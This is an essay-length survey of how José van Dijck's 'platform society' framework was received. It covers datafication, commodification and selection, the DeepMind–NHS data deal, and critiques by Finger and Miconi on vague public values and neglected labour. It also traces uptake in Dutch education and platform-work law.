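# Reception and criticisms of José van Dijck's platform society framework

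## The platform society framework and its uptake in research

"Platform society" is a media studies term for a society in which much of social and economic life takes place through online platforms such as Facebook, Uber and Airbnb. The best-known account is *The Platform Society* (van Dijck, Poell and de Waal, 2018), which examines how platforms affect public values in North America and western Europe. José van Dijck, a Dutch media scholar, was president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences from 2015 to 2018 and has been a distinguished university professor at Utrecht since 2017. Thomas Poell writes on social media, protest and journalism, and Martijn de Waal writes on digital media and urban public space.

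Van Dijck presented much of the framework before the book appeared, in an October 2016 keynote to the Association of Internet Researchers. Bruns's notes from the talk, *Towards the Platform Society* (2016), already include the five dominant American companies, the three "mechanisms" and the distinction between governance of platforms and governance by them. A few weeks later, van Dijck explained to Gollatz (2016), in *The power of platforms*, how her thinking had changed. Her 2013 solo book, *The Culture of Connectivity*, had still given users an active role, but she now thought that they had lost much of that power to automated selection. She dated the turn from networks to platforms to around 2008.

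Van Dijck and her two colleagues wrote against a business literature that celebrated a "platform revolution", in which individuals trade directly with one another and leave hotels, taxi firms and universities behind. They argue that platforms gradually spread into existing institutions and depend on them. An Airbnb host earns money from a spare room, but someone else enforces the fire rules and cleans the streets after the tourists. A Coursera student takes a free course that a university paid somebody to teach. On this view, the dispute over the platform society is about private gain and collective cost.

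### Platforms, their ecosystem and three mechanisms

Van Dijck and colleagues define a platform as a "programmable digital architecture designed to organize interactions between users", and they count companies and public bodies among the users. They add that the architecture serves the systematic collection, algorithmic processing, circulation and monetisation of user data. This purpose is mainly what distinguishes a platform from a plain online noticeboard, which also organises interactions. It fits a little awkwardly with the nonprofit platforms they later study, where partners and funders, if anyone, stand to make money.

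Platforms depend on one another and together form an ecosystem. Airbnb embeds Google Maps and checks the identity of hosts and guests through Facebook and Google logins. Spotify runs on Google's cloud and Netflix on Amazon's. The book's first chapter, *The Platform Society as a Contested Concept*, therefore distinguishes infrastructural platforms, on which others build, from sectoral platforms, which serve one field such as transport or education. The infrastructure includes search engines, app stores, cloud servers, login systems and payment services. In the West, the "Big Five" of Alphabet-Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft run most of it.

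Many sectoral platforms own no hotels or cars and employ no hosts or drivers. The authors call these platforms "connectors", and they call the parties that supply the service, such as drivers, newspapers or hospitals, "complementors". A company can change roles. Uber is a connector when it matches a driver with a passenger, and a complementor when a city's travel app lists it beside the trains. It would be infrastructure if it supplied its mapping data to other firms. The distinction matters for regulation because states write many of their rules sector by sector, while a company at the core of the ecosystem can combine data from every sector and deny that it belongs to any. Uber long refused to call itself a taxi business, and Facebook refused until 2017 to call itself a media organisation.

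Three mechanisms drive the ecosystem. One of them, datafication, turns activities into data, including many that nobody had quantified before. When a user clicks Facebook's "like" button on an outside website, the click appears in the user's News Feed and raises the count on the liked page. It also enters the aggregate statistics that Facebook gives to page owners, and Facebook adds it to the profile it uses to target advertisements. Data then circulate through application programming interfaces, which let outside software draw on a platform's data, and the platform's owner decides how much passes through. The authors call such data "precooked" because the available buttons determine in advance what a person can express.

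Commodification turns objects, activities, emotions and ideas into things that can be traded. Van Dijck and colleagues name four currencies: attention, data, users and money. The trade usually takes place in a multisided market, where a platform brings together distinct groups, such as readers and advertisers or riders and drivers. The platform lets one group in free or cheaply to attract the other. Each group's growth then draws in more of the other, and one firm may end up with the whole market. Van Dijck and colleagues think small sellers can benefit, since they can market a room or a ride. They also cite political economists on exploited labour and concentrated ownership, which is relevant to the later criticism that they neglect both.

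The authors use "selection" to mean the steering of what users see and do through personalised feeds, rankings, reputation scores and moderation. In their example, Occupy protesters in New York and Boston noticed in 2011 that their hashtags never reached Twitter's local lists of trending topics. Some suspected censorship, but the lists favoured terms whose use rose suddenly, whatever their total volume, so a topic that grew steadily could miss them. Editors, teachers and expert reviewers used to do the selecting. On platforms, algorithms and users do it together, and users learn to influence the results by retweeting en masse or by buying followers in the grey market.

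### The DeepMind deal as a test case

In February 2016 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), announced a partnership with DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence company. DeepMind was to build Streams, an app that would alert hospital staff to patients with kidney disease. Because there was no separate set of kidney records, the agreement gave DeepMind access to 1.6 million patients' current records and those from the previous five years, including details of HIV status, abortions and drug overdoses. Van Dijck and colleagues open their chapter on health with this deal, but they apply their full three-part analysis to three other platforms: the genetic-testing company 23andMe, the patient network PatientsLikeMe and the research app Parkinson mPower. Extending the analysis to DeepMind is a fair test of how widely the mechanisms apply.

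Datafication also applies here, but the emphasis shifts from producing data to circulating it. The hospitals had recorded their patients long before Google arrived, and patients generated no new data by clicking buttons. Notes made to treat one person were now used to predict illness in others, on a technology company's software. The project also drew on the records of far more people than the app was meant to help, because good predictions required them.

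Commodification explains the terms of the exchange. For the first five years, Google received free access to the records and supplied its software for a nominal fee, which observers expected to rise. The authors are concerned that Google would afterwards keep exclusive experience with a public body's data, a head start over other developers, and analytical knowledge that might become private property. They describe the same exchange at 23andMe, where customers pay between $99 and $199 for a test and more than 80 per cent agree to let the company use their data for research. In January 2015 the drug company Genentech paid 23andMe $60 million for access to the profiles of 3,000 people with Parkinson's disease, or about $20,000 a profile.

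Selection is harder to apply. Streams does filter, since it picks out the patients who need a doctor's attention. But van Dijck and colleagues define selection as a two-way process in which users' clicks and ratings shape what becomes visible to others, and a kidney alert involves little of that. They run into a similar difficulty with Parkinson mPower, where they use "selection" to mean sampling bias. The app collected data through iPhones, whose owners are on average younger, richer and better educated than the general population. That is a serious flaw in a study of Parkinson's disease, but it is different from a ranking algorithm, and using one word for both hides the difference. The concept seems to have been built for social media and to lose precision when applied to hospitals.

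The argument is strongest on who may use the knowledge that a company gains from a public health service, a question the law at first left aside. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, a British regulator, found that the data-sharing had broken the Data Protection Act. (Van Dijck and colleagues mistakenly credit this finding to the National Data Guardian, an adviser on health data who had called the legal basis inappropriate earlier that year.) Such a ruling protects privacy but does not settle who may use the knowledge, and van Dijck and colleagues want that question discussed too.

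### Who should anchor public values

*The Platform Society as a Contested Concept* borrows the management scholar Mark Moore's idea of public value, which is what an organisation contributes to the common good. The values include privacy, safety and accuracy, which protect individual consumers, and fairness, solidarity, accountability and democratic control, which concern society as a whole. The authors regard none of them as fixed. The book's normative claim is that companies, governments and civil society should share the work of building these values into platforms, and that local, national and supranational governments have a special responsibility because they can negotiate on behalf of citizens.

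*The Platform Society* asks what role platforms play in organising public values in American and western European societies. It also asks which actors are, or ought to be, responsible for keeping a platform society fair and under democratic control, which the authors consider the more urgent question. Answering it requires a political judgement, but the authors put most of their effort into the description that the first question requires. They state in the opening chapter that they are less concerned with developing a normative model of governance than with analysing the negotiations through which platforms become established in society. Their proposals appear only in the seventh and last chapter, and more than one reviewer found them weak.

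Amsterdam's dealings with Airbnb show what they mean by negotiation. The city wanted to stop private homes from turning into year-round hotels, but Airbnb refused to hand over data about its hosts, citing privacy. By Bruns's account, van Dijck suggested in her keynote of October 2016 that Airbnb could build a limit of sixty days a year into its platform. In December, the city and Airbnb announced that the company would enforce the city's sixty-day maximum. The deal did not bind Airbnb's many competitors, and in October 2017 the council added a local register for tourist rentals. A value that began as a matter for housing policy thus came to depend partly on a company's software and partly on a public register. The authors report that policymakers saw the December deal as a promising first step, and they describe the register as the provisional high point of a negotiation that was still going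 on as they wrote.

### Reviews

Early reviews praised the book mainly for the perspective it offers on platforms. Plantin (2018), in *Review essay*, discussed it together with Tarleton Gillespie's *Custodians of the Internet*, a study of content moderation, and called the two "major references" on the social challenges of platforms. Plantin valued the shift from single websites to an ecosystem because it shows public bodies as both users and regulators of platforms. He also praised the book's use of the same three mechanisms across four sectors (news, urban transport, health and education), which lets readers compare them. Data capture, for example, ranges from health trackers to the pace at which students work through an online course, and commodification is most extreme in 23andMe's partnerships with drug companies. Plantin was a sympathetic reader, and the book discusses at some length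 an article he co-wrote on how platforms and infrastructures converge, calling it insightful.

In *The Platform Society*, a review in a Nordic journal of science and technology studies, Bye (2020) called the book's diagnosis "timely and necessary" and particularly recommended the health chapter for its treatment of partnerships like DeepMind's. Bye is more reserved about the book's practical use. The review quotes van Dijck and colleagues' statement that a taxonomy of platforms could help legislators update their rules, but Bye considers the taxonomy a "rudimentary" outline that nonetheless succeeds in identifying large-scale concerns. Legislators would want to know which duties attach to which type of platform, and this is hard to write into a statute when a platform's role shifts with context, as Uber's does.

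### From citation to use

Later research uses the framework to varying degrees, from borrowing its name to applying it as a method. Citation counts do not distinguish between these uses. For example, *The platformization of primary education in The Netherlands* (Kerssens and van Dijck, 2021) had 27 CrossRef citations and about 11,000 views in an undated count on the journal's website. Because this is one specialised article on Dutch schools, its citation count indicates little about the book's reach, and it does not show how the citing authors used the framework.

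Van Dijck and Poell did much of the early development of the framework. With David Nieborg, they published *Platformisation* (Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck, 2019) in a series on concepts of the digital society in the journal *Internet Policy Review*. In the book, platformization had meant the transformation of whole sectors as connectors and complementors shape each other. The article widened it to the spread of platforms' infrastructures, economic processes and forms of governance through different spheres of life, along with the cultural habits that form around them. This made the concept easier to use for people who had no interest in Uber or Coursera. Anne Helmond had already written of the "platformization of the web" in 2015. Even so, Selwyn's podcast notes in *Fostering autonomy in the platformised classroom* trace the concept to the group around van Dijck, which suggests how closely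 education researchers now associate it with that group.

Van Dijck's solo article "Seeing the forest for the trees" (2021) redrew the model of the ecosystem as a tree, with digital infrastructures as the roots, intermediary platforms such as app stores and social networks as the trunk, and sectoral applications as the branches. The 2018 book had located power in one infrastructural core that included both cloud servers and social networks, with little detail about its layers. The tree separates them, which makes it easier to see when a company controls several levels.

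Outside this circle, platform governance became a research field at about the same time. Robert Gorwa's article "What is platform governance?" (2019) set out an agenda for it that combined media studies with political science and international relations. Gorwa used the term for the layers of relationships between companies, users, advertisers, governments and other political actors in "today's platform society". The phrase and the list of actors are close to those of van Dijck and colleagues. But Gorwa's interest in how companies' own rules interact with outside political pressure owes at least as much to Gillespie and to older theories of governance, so the article reflects a shared field more than the influence of one book.

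Some studies borrow only a specific part of the framework, and quote it directly. *Everyday approaches to platform mediated personalized learning in secondary schools* (2024), a Swiss case study, quotes the book's definition of a platform and applies it to school software. The quotation omits, with an ellipsis, van Dijck and colleagues' specification that users include companies and public bodies. The study therefore applies to classrooms a definition that was written to bring in institutions. Even some of the framework's critics adopt the definition.

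Other scholars adopt the framework's name and general outlook. Biancalana and Goglio (2025), in *Introduction*, open a volume from the University of Turin by crediting the "seminal" book *The Platform Society* with the term "platform society" and the idea that platforms and social structures shape each other. The volume's nine chapters cover education, discrimination, media, institutions and the environment. Its agenda focuses on digital skills and how online inequalities repeat offline ones, rather than on datafication, commodification and selection. Goglio finds, for example, that better-educated Europeans are more likely to use online courses, a result that does not depend on a theory of platform mechanisms. Biancalana's chapter examines protests against data centres, a topic outside the four sectors covered in *The Platform Society*.

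The most sustained use has come from Utrecht University, where van Dijck works. According to *Introduction* (van Dijck, van Es and colleagues, 2025), some forty to fifty researchers from law, public management, philosophy, information science and other disciplines collaborated there over four years in a programme called Governing the Digital Society. The resulting volume studies how technologies govern societies as well as how societies should govern technologies. The programme brought media scholars together with computational linguists and human-rights lawyers, who do not usually share their vocabulary. It is limited evidence of independent uptake, however, because van Dijck co-edited the volume and her 2021 Spinoza Prize, a Dutch research award, made it possible.

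### Dutch primary schools

In a chapter of the Utrecht volume, *Fostering Autonomy in the Digital Classroom*, Kerssens and van Es (2025) use the framework to ask how primary schools in the Netherlands can keep control of their data and their teaching as both move onto platforms. In a study for the Dutch education ministry, the research firm Dialogic found that almost every school board uses Microsoft 365 for administration and that a majority use Google Workspace for teaching. Guido de Moor, a senior researcher at Dialogic, thought "addicted" too strong a word but called the schools' dependence on these products significant.

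Besides these general tools, schools use adaptive learning platforms, which set each child's exercises according to their previous answers. Kerssens, in *International Perspectives*, reports that more than half of Dutch primary schools use them, and that one of them, Snappet, relies on Amazon's machine learning. The distinction between sectoral and infrastructural platforms is useful here because teachers deal with Snappet, an educational product, while part of what makes it work belongs to Amazon, which has no particular tie to schools. The framework's mechanisms also apply, and selection fits better than it did in the hospital. The system turns children's answers into data and uses them to choose the next task, which a teacher would otherwise do. Van Dijck and colleagues had asked in 2018 whether teachers and schools would keep control of the learning process.

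Kerssens and van Es sharpen that question by dividing digital autonomy into data autonomy, which is control over what happens to pupils' information, and pedagogical autonomy, which is control over how and what children learn. They want the governance of educational platforms, which has concentrated on data, to cover pedagogy too, because a school may have an excellent privacy contract and still let software choose exercises by criteria no teacher can inspect.

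A single primary school has almost no bargaining power against Google, so Kerssens and van Es propose joint action by schools, public organisations and educational-technology firms, which might also build alternative digital systems together. SIVON, a cooperative of Dutch school boards, has already negotiated with Google. *Digital autonomy in education*, Utrecht University's report on a symposium of about seventy researchers, teachers and officials, discusses these negotiations, which are a concrete example of the shared responsibility the book calls for. The steps towards pedagogical autonomy are still proposals, and their effect in the classroom is not yet known. Kerssens and van Es are also close colleagues of van Dijck. Kerssens wrote the 2021 article on Dutch schools with her, and van Es is her co-editor.

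### Influence on law

No evidence links the book to the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, the two European Union laws of 2022 that set duties for large platforms. The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", a term van Dijck and her colleagues had applied to infrastructural platforms four years earlier, but the word was already common in competition policy, so its use in the law doesn't show that the book had any influence. The researchers did try to reach people in government. A Dutch report written for policymakers in December 2016 was a precursor to the book, and the Utrecht researchers regularly meet officials, police officers and teachers. The Digital Services Act appears in their 2025 volume as an object of study. In it, the legal scholar Jacob van de Kerkhof examines whether the act's rules on "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in reporting unlawful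 content, are compatible with freedom of expression.

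## Whether "public values" is too vague to guide regulation

A legislator who wants platforms to respect public values has to know which values those are and what each requires of a company. Matthias Finger doubts that van Dijck, Poell and de Waal explain this in *The Platform Society*. He reviewed the book in *Digital Governance Book Review* for the Center for Digital Trust at EPFL, a Swiss technology university. The review is undated, but Finger describes the book as already five years old, so he probably wrote it in about 2023.

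### Finger's review

Finger admires most of the book. He calls its analysis of platforms "still among the best available today", and he values the distinction between infrastructural and sectoral platforms because it has consequences for regulation. As he reads the book, datafication, commodification and selection standardise people's behaviour while seeming to personalise it. A newspaper reader receives separate articles picked to suit her and a student assembles single online courses, but in both cases commercial software shapes the choice. Finger compares the result to the "one-dimensional man" of the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, whose work he suspects the authors don't know. He thinks the news chapter is the best of the four on sectors and finds the other three rather anecdotal, including the health chapter that Bye recommended.

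He finds the remedies in the last chapter disappointing. He complains that the authors confuse "public interest", "collective interest", "common interest", "public services" and "public values". He cannot tell which values they want platforms to embody, or whose values these are. He asks which governments and companies would share the work, and who would represent civil society. He sees their proposal as the stakeholder analysis found in business-school literature.

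Finger also objects that *The Platform Society* answers a structural problem with an ethical remedy. If datafication, commodification and selection are how platforms work and make money, better values will not remove the cause. Finger considers the public interest a political concept, so he expected a political remedy and a fuller account of what governments can still do. The book instead proposes that values "guide" platform design, where he would have preferred "regulate". He concedes in his closing sentence that guidance might be the only realistic remedy, because governments themselves now run on platforms.

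The review conflates three objections that need different answers: "public values" has no clear definition, the values conflict however well they are defined, and nobody has the authority to decide which should win. A clear definition could resolve the vagueness, but it would not show a regulator whether privacy outranks safety, or give anyone the authority to decide.

### What the term covers

*The Platform Society* does define "public values", though loosely, and Finger is right that its use of the term shifts. The book borrows "public value" in the singular from Mark Moore, meaning a contribution to the common good, but it mostly uses the plural, meaning standards such as privacy and fairness. An organisation can pursue the common good while violating those standards, as the Royal Free did when it shared data unlawfully to improve kidney care.

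The list of values also changes from text to text. In *Governing digital societies* (2020), which a Brazilian journal republished in translation as *Governando sociedades digitais* (2022), van Dijck names privacy, security, accuracy and transparency as the values at stake in Europe's disputes with technology companies. She adds a broader group: democratic control of the public sphere, a level playing field, non-discrimination, fairness in tax and labour, and clear accountability. She gives no test for what belongs on the list, which omits solidarity, though the book included it, and includes the level playing field, a principle of competition policy.

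Lists of public values were already long when people began applying them to platforms. In 2007, the public administration scholars Torben Beck Jørgensen and Barry Bozeman published an inventory of 72 public values from their field's literature. It included both openness and secrecy, so a legislator cannot tell from the term "public values" alone what to require.

The best reply to the charge that "public values" is too vague is that law has long used open terms. Statutes require "reasonable" care or "fair" dealing, and courts and regulators work out what those words mean over many cases. An open term does little harm if some institution has the power to settle its meaning, but without one, platform companies can settle it themselves.

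In *Governing principles*, Scharlach, Hallinan and Shifman (2024) compared the privacy policies, terms of service and community guidelines of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok, counting value words and reading how the policies used them. The principles of expression, community, safety, choice and improvement recurred on all five platforms. Each can serve the public or a narrow corporate aim, and the researchers conclude that this double meaning lets companies reinterpret the words to suit themselves. The policies also often make users responsible for upholding a value, so a platform can profess "safety" while leaving users to protect themselves.

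This evidence shows how companies word their policies, not how they act on them. But it matters for any plan to negotiate values with companies, because the parties may agree on a word and mean different things by it. *Beyond Neutrality*, a related study by Hallinan, Scharlach and Shifman, compared what Twitter and Instagram users posted about engagement and authenticity with the platforms' policies, and found that users and platforms framed both values differently.

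Van Dijck has helped to show that "public values" can be defined more precisely. In *Creating PublicSpaces*, Bogaerts, van Dijck and Zuckerman (2023) describe a self-audit developed by PublicSpaces, a coalition of more than thirty Dutch public media and cultural organisations. One member, the public broadcaster VPRO, has a legal duty to uphold values such as privacy and autonomy. It makes a documentary series that criticises the big technology companies and promotes it on Facebook and YouTube.

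The audit, which the coalition calls the Digital Power Wash, starts with a list of every digital tool an organisation uses. Staff then answer yes-or-no questions about each tool under five headings: openness, transparency, accountability, autonomy and user-centredness, which includes privacy. The answers produce a score from 0 to 100. The score depends on the tool's settings as well as the tool itself, so Google Analytics scores higher on privacy if the organisation hides the part of an internet address that identifies a visitor. The audit is specific enough to act on, and it partly answers Finger's question, "which ones?"

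But the coalition still had to choose how to rank the headings, and it ranked them equally, with each counting for 20 per cent of the score. A tool that met every requirement except those on user-centredness would score 80, the same as a tool that failed only on openness.

### When the values conflict

In the introduction to the 2025 Utrecht volume, van Dijck and colleagues write that nobody can buy public values "off the shelf" and build them into technology. They say good governance requires negotiation, much of it within particular sectors or institutions such as schools, hospitals and city councils. They give three pairs of conflicting values: privacy and security, accuracy and democratic control, and fairness and efficiency. This is the nearest thing to a reply to Finger, though they did not write it as one. Van Dijck had already used the "off the shelf" phrase in her 2020 article, about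 three years before Finger's review.

The reply makes clear that the authors left the content of their list open on purpose, because a hospital and a newspaper owe the public different things. But they also concede a good part of Finger's point. If the content emerges only from negotiation, the term "public values" cannot guide the negotiators, and a regulator must wait for the result. Pairing fairness with efficiency makes the term even harder to use as a guide, because Uber and Airbnb offer their customers efficiency. If efficiency counts as a public value, a company can defend its business in the same terms its critics use.

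A conflict over identity on social networks shows how much the negotiating approach can help a regulator. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many users left for Mastodon, which consists of thousands of independently run servers. In *Decentralized Online Social Networks*, Sanders and van Dijck (2025) argue against simply treating such decentralised networks as the ethical alternative to Facebook or X, as many commentators do. They divide decentralisation into six choices, three technical (software, protocols and servers) and three organisational (content moderation, ownership and business model), and ask which values each choice favours.

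Public values can conflict when a network decides whether users must prove who they are. Letting anyone join without identification favours openness and inclusion, but security may require a verified identity that stays with a person across the whole network, so that someone banned from one server cannot simply return on another. Mastodon servers exchange messages using a shared set of rules, the ActivityPub protocol. Mastodon has no central login, and each server handles its own usernames and passwords. Matrix, another decentralised protocol, permits a single point of entry where the network can identify users. Engineers who choose between the two therefore favour one value over another before anyone has written rules about conduct.

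Sanders and van Dijck discuss an electronic identity that reveals only one relevant fact about a person. A user could prove that she is an adult, for instance, without giving her name. This eases the conflict between privacy and security, but it may reduce inclusion, because people know passwords better and an unfamiliar system may keep out those with few digital skills.

The choice of servers involves a similar trade-off. Spreading data over many servers makes it harder to profile users and avoids a single point of failure. BlueSky, which Sanders and van Dijck describe as running on one server despite its decentralised protocol, makes it easier to join and find people, but also easier for its operator to combine personal data. Mastodon is less decentralised than it looks. Sanders and van Dijck cite research from 2019 in which three cloud providers hosted about two-thirds of its users, with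 30 per cent on Amazon.

The heuristic usefully shows that a law simply requiring social networks to decentralise would be a poor way to protect privacy or safety, and that a network can mix central and decentralised parts. But a regulator deciding whether to make identification compulsory would still have no answer. A dissident has good reason to fear such a rule, while someone who receives threats has good reason to want it. Sanders and van Dijck help the regulator see what each would lose, but they don't say whose loss should count for more. The framework does work as an aid to deliberation, which is how they present it.

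### Who decides

Finger's complaint that the authors prefer guidance to regulation fits the book better than it fits van Dijck's later work. In the 2020 article, van Dijck argues that companies, citizens and public bodies have different interests, so governments must act as legislator, regulator, moderator and enforcer. Her examples include the European Union's data protection law, its fines on Google, and the German parliament's 24-hour deadline for social networks to take down hate speech and fake news. These are legal duties with penalties, which Finger could hardly call merely ethical. His own alternative treats the public interest as political, but he doesn't say what it contains or who should define it, so the question "whose values?" is as hard for him as for the authors.

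Van Dijck also explains that each sector used to have its own arrangements for deciding who had authority over values. Journalists regulated accuracy and impartiality through professional codes, city councils regulated urban transport, and schools, the government and parents shared responsibility for protecting pupils. Platform companies got around these arrangements by claiming to be mere connectors. In December 2017, the European Union's highest court rejected that claim in Uber's case and confirmed that the company provides a transport service. The judges could decide which body of rules applied without a theory of public values, and they left the authorities who already regulated taxis to balance cheap rides, safety and fair competition.

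This answer works well for sectoral platforms but much less well for infrastructural ones. An app store or a cloud service has customers in every sector, so no city council or professional body is the obvious one to decide what it owes the public. Van Dijck and her co-authors argued in 2018 that infrastructural platforms hold the most power. In the 2025 introduction, van Dijck and colleagues say they hope to find general rules that hold across sectors, at levels from the single institution to the European Union. They do not say which level should prevail when rules at different levels conflict, and they accept that standards of good governance differ between societies. Whether governments have enough power to enforce any such rules, and whether corporate power needs a separate test of legitimacy, are further questions.

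Dutch public broadcasting has both a written list of values and a recognised authority, so it offers a test of whether these are enough. The law requires public media to serve the democratic, social and cultural needs of society. The governing body, the NPO, works with eight defined values, including independence, trustworthiness and diversity, and divides airtime and money among the broadcasters. For *Platform Imaginaries and Dutch Public Service Media*, Van Es and Poell (2020) interviewed fifteen people from the NPO, the broadcasters, an audience measurement service and the ministry responsible for media between March 2018 and February 2019. They also examined the main policy documents on how public broadcasters should use platforms.

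Van Es and Poell found that the NPO and the broadcasters disagreed about which public values should come first. The NPO prioritised independence and reliability and wanted viewers to watch programmes on its own online service. It allowed broadcasters to post at most five minutes of promotional material per episode on social media. The broadcasters cared more about reach, especially among the young, and argued that they should go where the public is. Some ignored the rule and uploaded whole episodes. Both sides could appeal to a public value, since universality, the duty to reach everyone, is one of the oldest principles of public broadcasting. Van Es and Poell observe that on platforms this duty tends to be reduced to audience figures.

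The disagreement was partly about facts. Broadcasters often inferred from their own children's habits that young people had given up television, while the NPO's 2018 research found that scheduled television still mattered for reaching them. Nobody could settle this because each platform defines a "view" differently and the broadcasters were reluctant to share their figures. Van Es and Poell recommend better comparative audience data before anyone commits to a strategy, and they want the government to reward values other than reach.

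Fifteen interviews in one unusually fragmented system are a small sample, and Poell co-wrote the book under discussion. Still, the result is a problem for both Finger's position and the book's. These values had definitions, a legal basis and a body to enforce them, yet the people bound by them still disagreed about which should take priority. In October 2019 a new policy gave the broadcasters more room to distribute their programmes on social media.

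## Whether negotiation can restrain platform companies

The Dutch broadcasters were arguing with a body that divides their money and airtime. A city that negotiates with Uber or Airbnb has less to bargain with, and the company may lose revenue by keeping the agreement. Political economists think *The Platform Society* says too little about how the companies make that revenue and at whose expense. Scholars of regulation doubt that a company should help write its own rules.

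### Miconi's review

Miconi (2020), reviewing the book for the *International Journal of Communication*, calls it "an excellent essay" but thinks it fails as a general theory of contemporary society. One reason is that van Dijck and colleagues don't compare their account with existing theories of how capitalism has changed since the age of mass production, as the sociologist Manuel Castells did when he described the "network society" in 1996. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the power of Google or Amazon is new or part of an old cycle in which markets open up and a few firms then take them over. Van Dijck's date of 2008 for the turn to platforms does not settle this question.

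Miconi also objects that "platform" describes companies without explaining them. The book's five infrastructural companies are simply the newspapers' "Big Five", and they earn their money in different ways. Data are central to a company like Facebook, but Amazon mostly uses them to profile its market, and Miconi considers Apple basically an industrial company. This objection damages the book's definition of platforms, which says that they monetise data, more than its account of power, since Apple decides which apps reach an iPhone whether its profit comes from data or from handsets. But a regulator needs to know where the profit comes from, because a ban on targeted advertising would hurt Facebook badly and Apple hardly at all.

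In Miconi's view, the authors share a wider tendency to treat data as the main source of value in digital capitalism, and so they overlook outsourced manufacturing, financial profit, and paid and unpaid work. He finds very little in the book about conflict between workers and owners, even in the gig economy, where platforms themselves cause it. He credits Gelderblom (2019) with making this point earlier, in a review of the book for *Partecipazione e conflitto*. Miconi is also surprised that the authors find datafication both empowering and disempowering, since one could say that of almost any technology. He thinks that taking the concept seriously should have led them to the more radical conclusion that structures matter more than individual choices.

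### A €20 fare

Miconi's main objection is to the book's use of "commodification". The book's definition sounds Marxist to him, but it describes the platform business as a multisided market, in which the parties seek agreement. Miconi finds that model acceptable in itself but "totally incompatible" with the idea of exploitation. In Marx's theory, the owners of the means of production take value from workers before the two sides meet in the job market.

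Suppose a passenger pays €20 for a ride, of which the platform keeps €5 and the driver gets €15. In the multisided-market model, the platform serves both of them, and the €5 is its fee for bringing them together. If the fee is too high, the remedy is a competitor that charges €3, or a legal cap. In Marx's theory, the driver's work produces the value, and the company can take €5 of it because it owns the app that brings in the passengers. A competitor that charged €3 would take less, but in the same way. This is why Miconi thinks that profits and costs in the market make no real difference.

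The Marxist reading also has a difficulty, because drivers usually supply their own cars, whereas Marx's factory workers sold their labour because somebody else owned the machines. Treating drivers like those workers requires arguing that the app matters more than the car. That is plausible where a single app handles most of a city's rides, but much less so where drivers switch between several.

Van Dijck and colleagues can use the word "commodification" without accepting Marx's theory of value. They define it as something becoming tradable and do not specify where its value comes from. The economic historian Karl Polanyi wrote at length about land and labour becoming commodities without adopting Marx's theory. Miconi's criticism is stronger without the argument over vocabulary. Anyone who talks about exploited labour needs to explain when a fee becomes exploitative, and the multisided-market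 model alone is not enough to do so.

### Srnicek and the platform worker

Miconi finds a more concrete treatment of labour in Nick Srnicek's *Platform Capitalism*, which predates *The Platform Society*. According to van Doorn (2018), in *The Parameters of Platform Capitalism*, Srnicek also provides the history that Miconi finds missing, tracing platforms to the downturn of the 1970s, the dot-com boom and crash, and the aftermath of the 2007–8 financial crisis, when companies had too much cash and many workers had insecure jobs. He sorts platforms into five types: advertising, cloud, industrial, product and "lean". Uber is a lean platform that depends on other companies for computing and on its drivers for labour, and Srnicek doubts that such a business can last.

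Srnicek sees gig work as the acceleration of a long trend towards precarious employment. Van Doorn thinks this misses what is new about it, such as software that manages workers. He also faults Srnicek's account for largely limiting the role of governments to monetary policy, when the Reagan administration actively fought organised labour and promoted "flexible" work. He calls Srnicek's own proposals, which include publicly owned platforms, "little more than afterthoughts". *Platform Capitalism* offers an explanation of where platforms came from that *The Platform Society* lacks, but it leaves out most of what van Dijck and colleagues say about schools, hospitals and city councils. Miconi later discussed both theories in a chapter of *Digital Platforms and Algorithmic Subjectivities* and found something critical missing from each.

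The Utrecht group has since given some attention to labour. In a chapter of *Governing the Digital Society* (van Dijck, van Es and colleagues, 2025), Gabriël van Rosmalen examines the European Union's directive on platform work. The directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. Van Rosmalen considers this a step in the right direction but is unsure whether workers will benefit. He wants legislators to focus more on platform cooperatives, which workers own and run democratically. In the invented example, a cooperative's drivers might still pay €5 a ride, but they would vote on the amount and own whatever the money bought.

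In a law journal article, van Rosmalen (2025) also argues for a more active use of competition law. This law can treat self-employed drivers who agree on a price as a cartel, so exempting some workers removes one obstacle to bargaining. Van Rosmalen also wants the law to regulate dominant platforms directly and reduce workers' dependence on them.

This only partly answers Miconi. Such cooperatives are still relatively rare, though their number is growing slowly and steadily, according to a study by Damion Bunders and Tine De Moor that Institutions for Collective Action presents in *Paper on the development of platform cooperatives in the European gig economy*. Van Rosmalen's case for worker ownership is also an addition to the framework, as it does not follow from datafication, commodification or selection.

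### The case for shared responsibility

Miconi and Gelderblom reviewed the book. Scholars of regulation discuss the kind of remedy it proposes, mostly without making the book their subject. *Governing online platforms* (Helberger, Pierson and Poell, 2018) is the most closely connected to the book, since it shares an author with it and cites it as forthcoming. The paper gives the fullest argument for dividing responsibility among companies, governments and users.

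Helberger and colleagues start from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody is clearly responsible for it. The law usually holds one central actor responsible, such as an editor or an employer. This approach suits Facebook poorly because its users choose their friends and decide what to post, while the company designs the rankings and buttons that influence them. Helberger and colleagues want each party's responsibility to match its capacity to act. A social network controls its design, so it could recommend opposing views or offer an "I disagree" button. Users can fairly take on responsibility only when they have enough knowledge and real alternatives.

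In their procedure, the parties first define the values at stake in a sector, and each accepts a part in realising them. The parties then deliberate until they agree, and turn the agreement into regulations, company rules and software. Governments set the framework, monitor compliance and step in if necessary, but leave companies some room to experiment.

The argument is strong on hate speech and false news. There is good reason to involve others in these decisions, because a government that decides alone what people may say endangers free expression, and a company that decides alone will follow its commercial interests. The argument is much weaker on Uber, one of Helberger and colleagues' own cases, because a single company designed the system and the problem of many hands hardly arises. Drivers had fifteen seconds to respond to a request, without knowing the destination or the fare. They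 risked removal from the platform if they accepted too few rides, and the required share ranged from 80 to 95 per cent depending on the city. Helberger and colleagues cite a nine-month study by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, who concluded that keeping drivers and riders poorly informed was fundamental to Uber's business model.

Helberger and colleagues, including Poell, want Uber to share more information with drivers and make sure they earn a fair minimum wage, so Poell at least had not overlooked labour. But they offer little reason to expect that Uber would agree to give up a profitable advantage unless a government was ready to impose the change.

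### Whether deliberation changes the business

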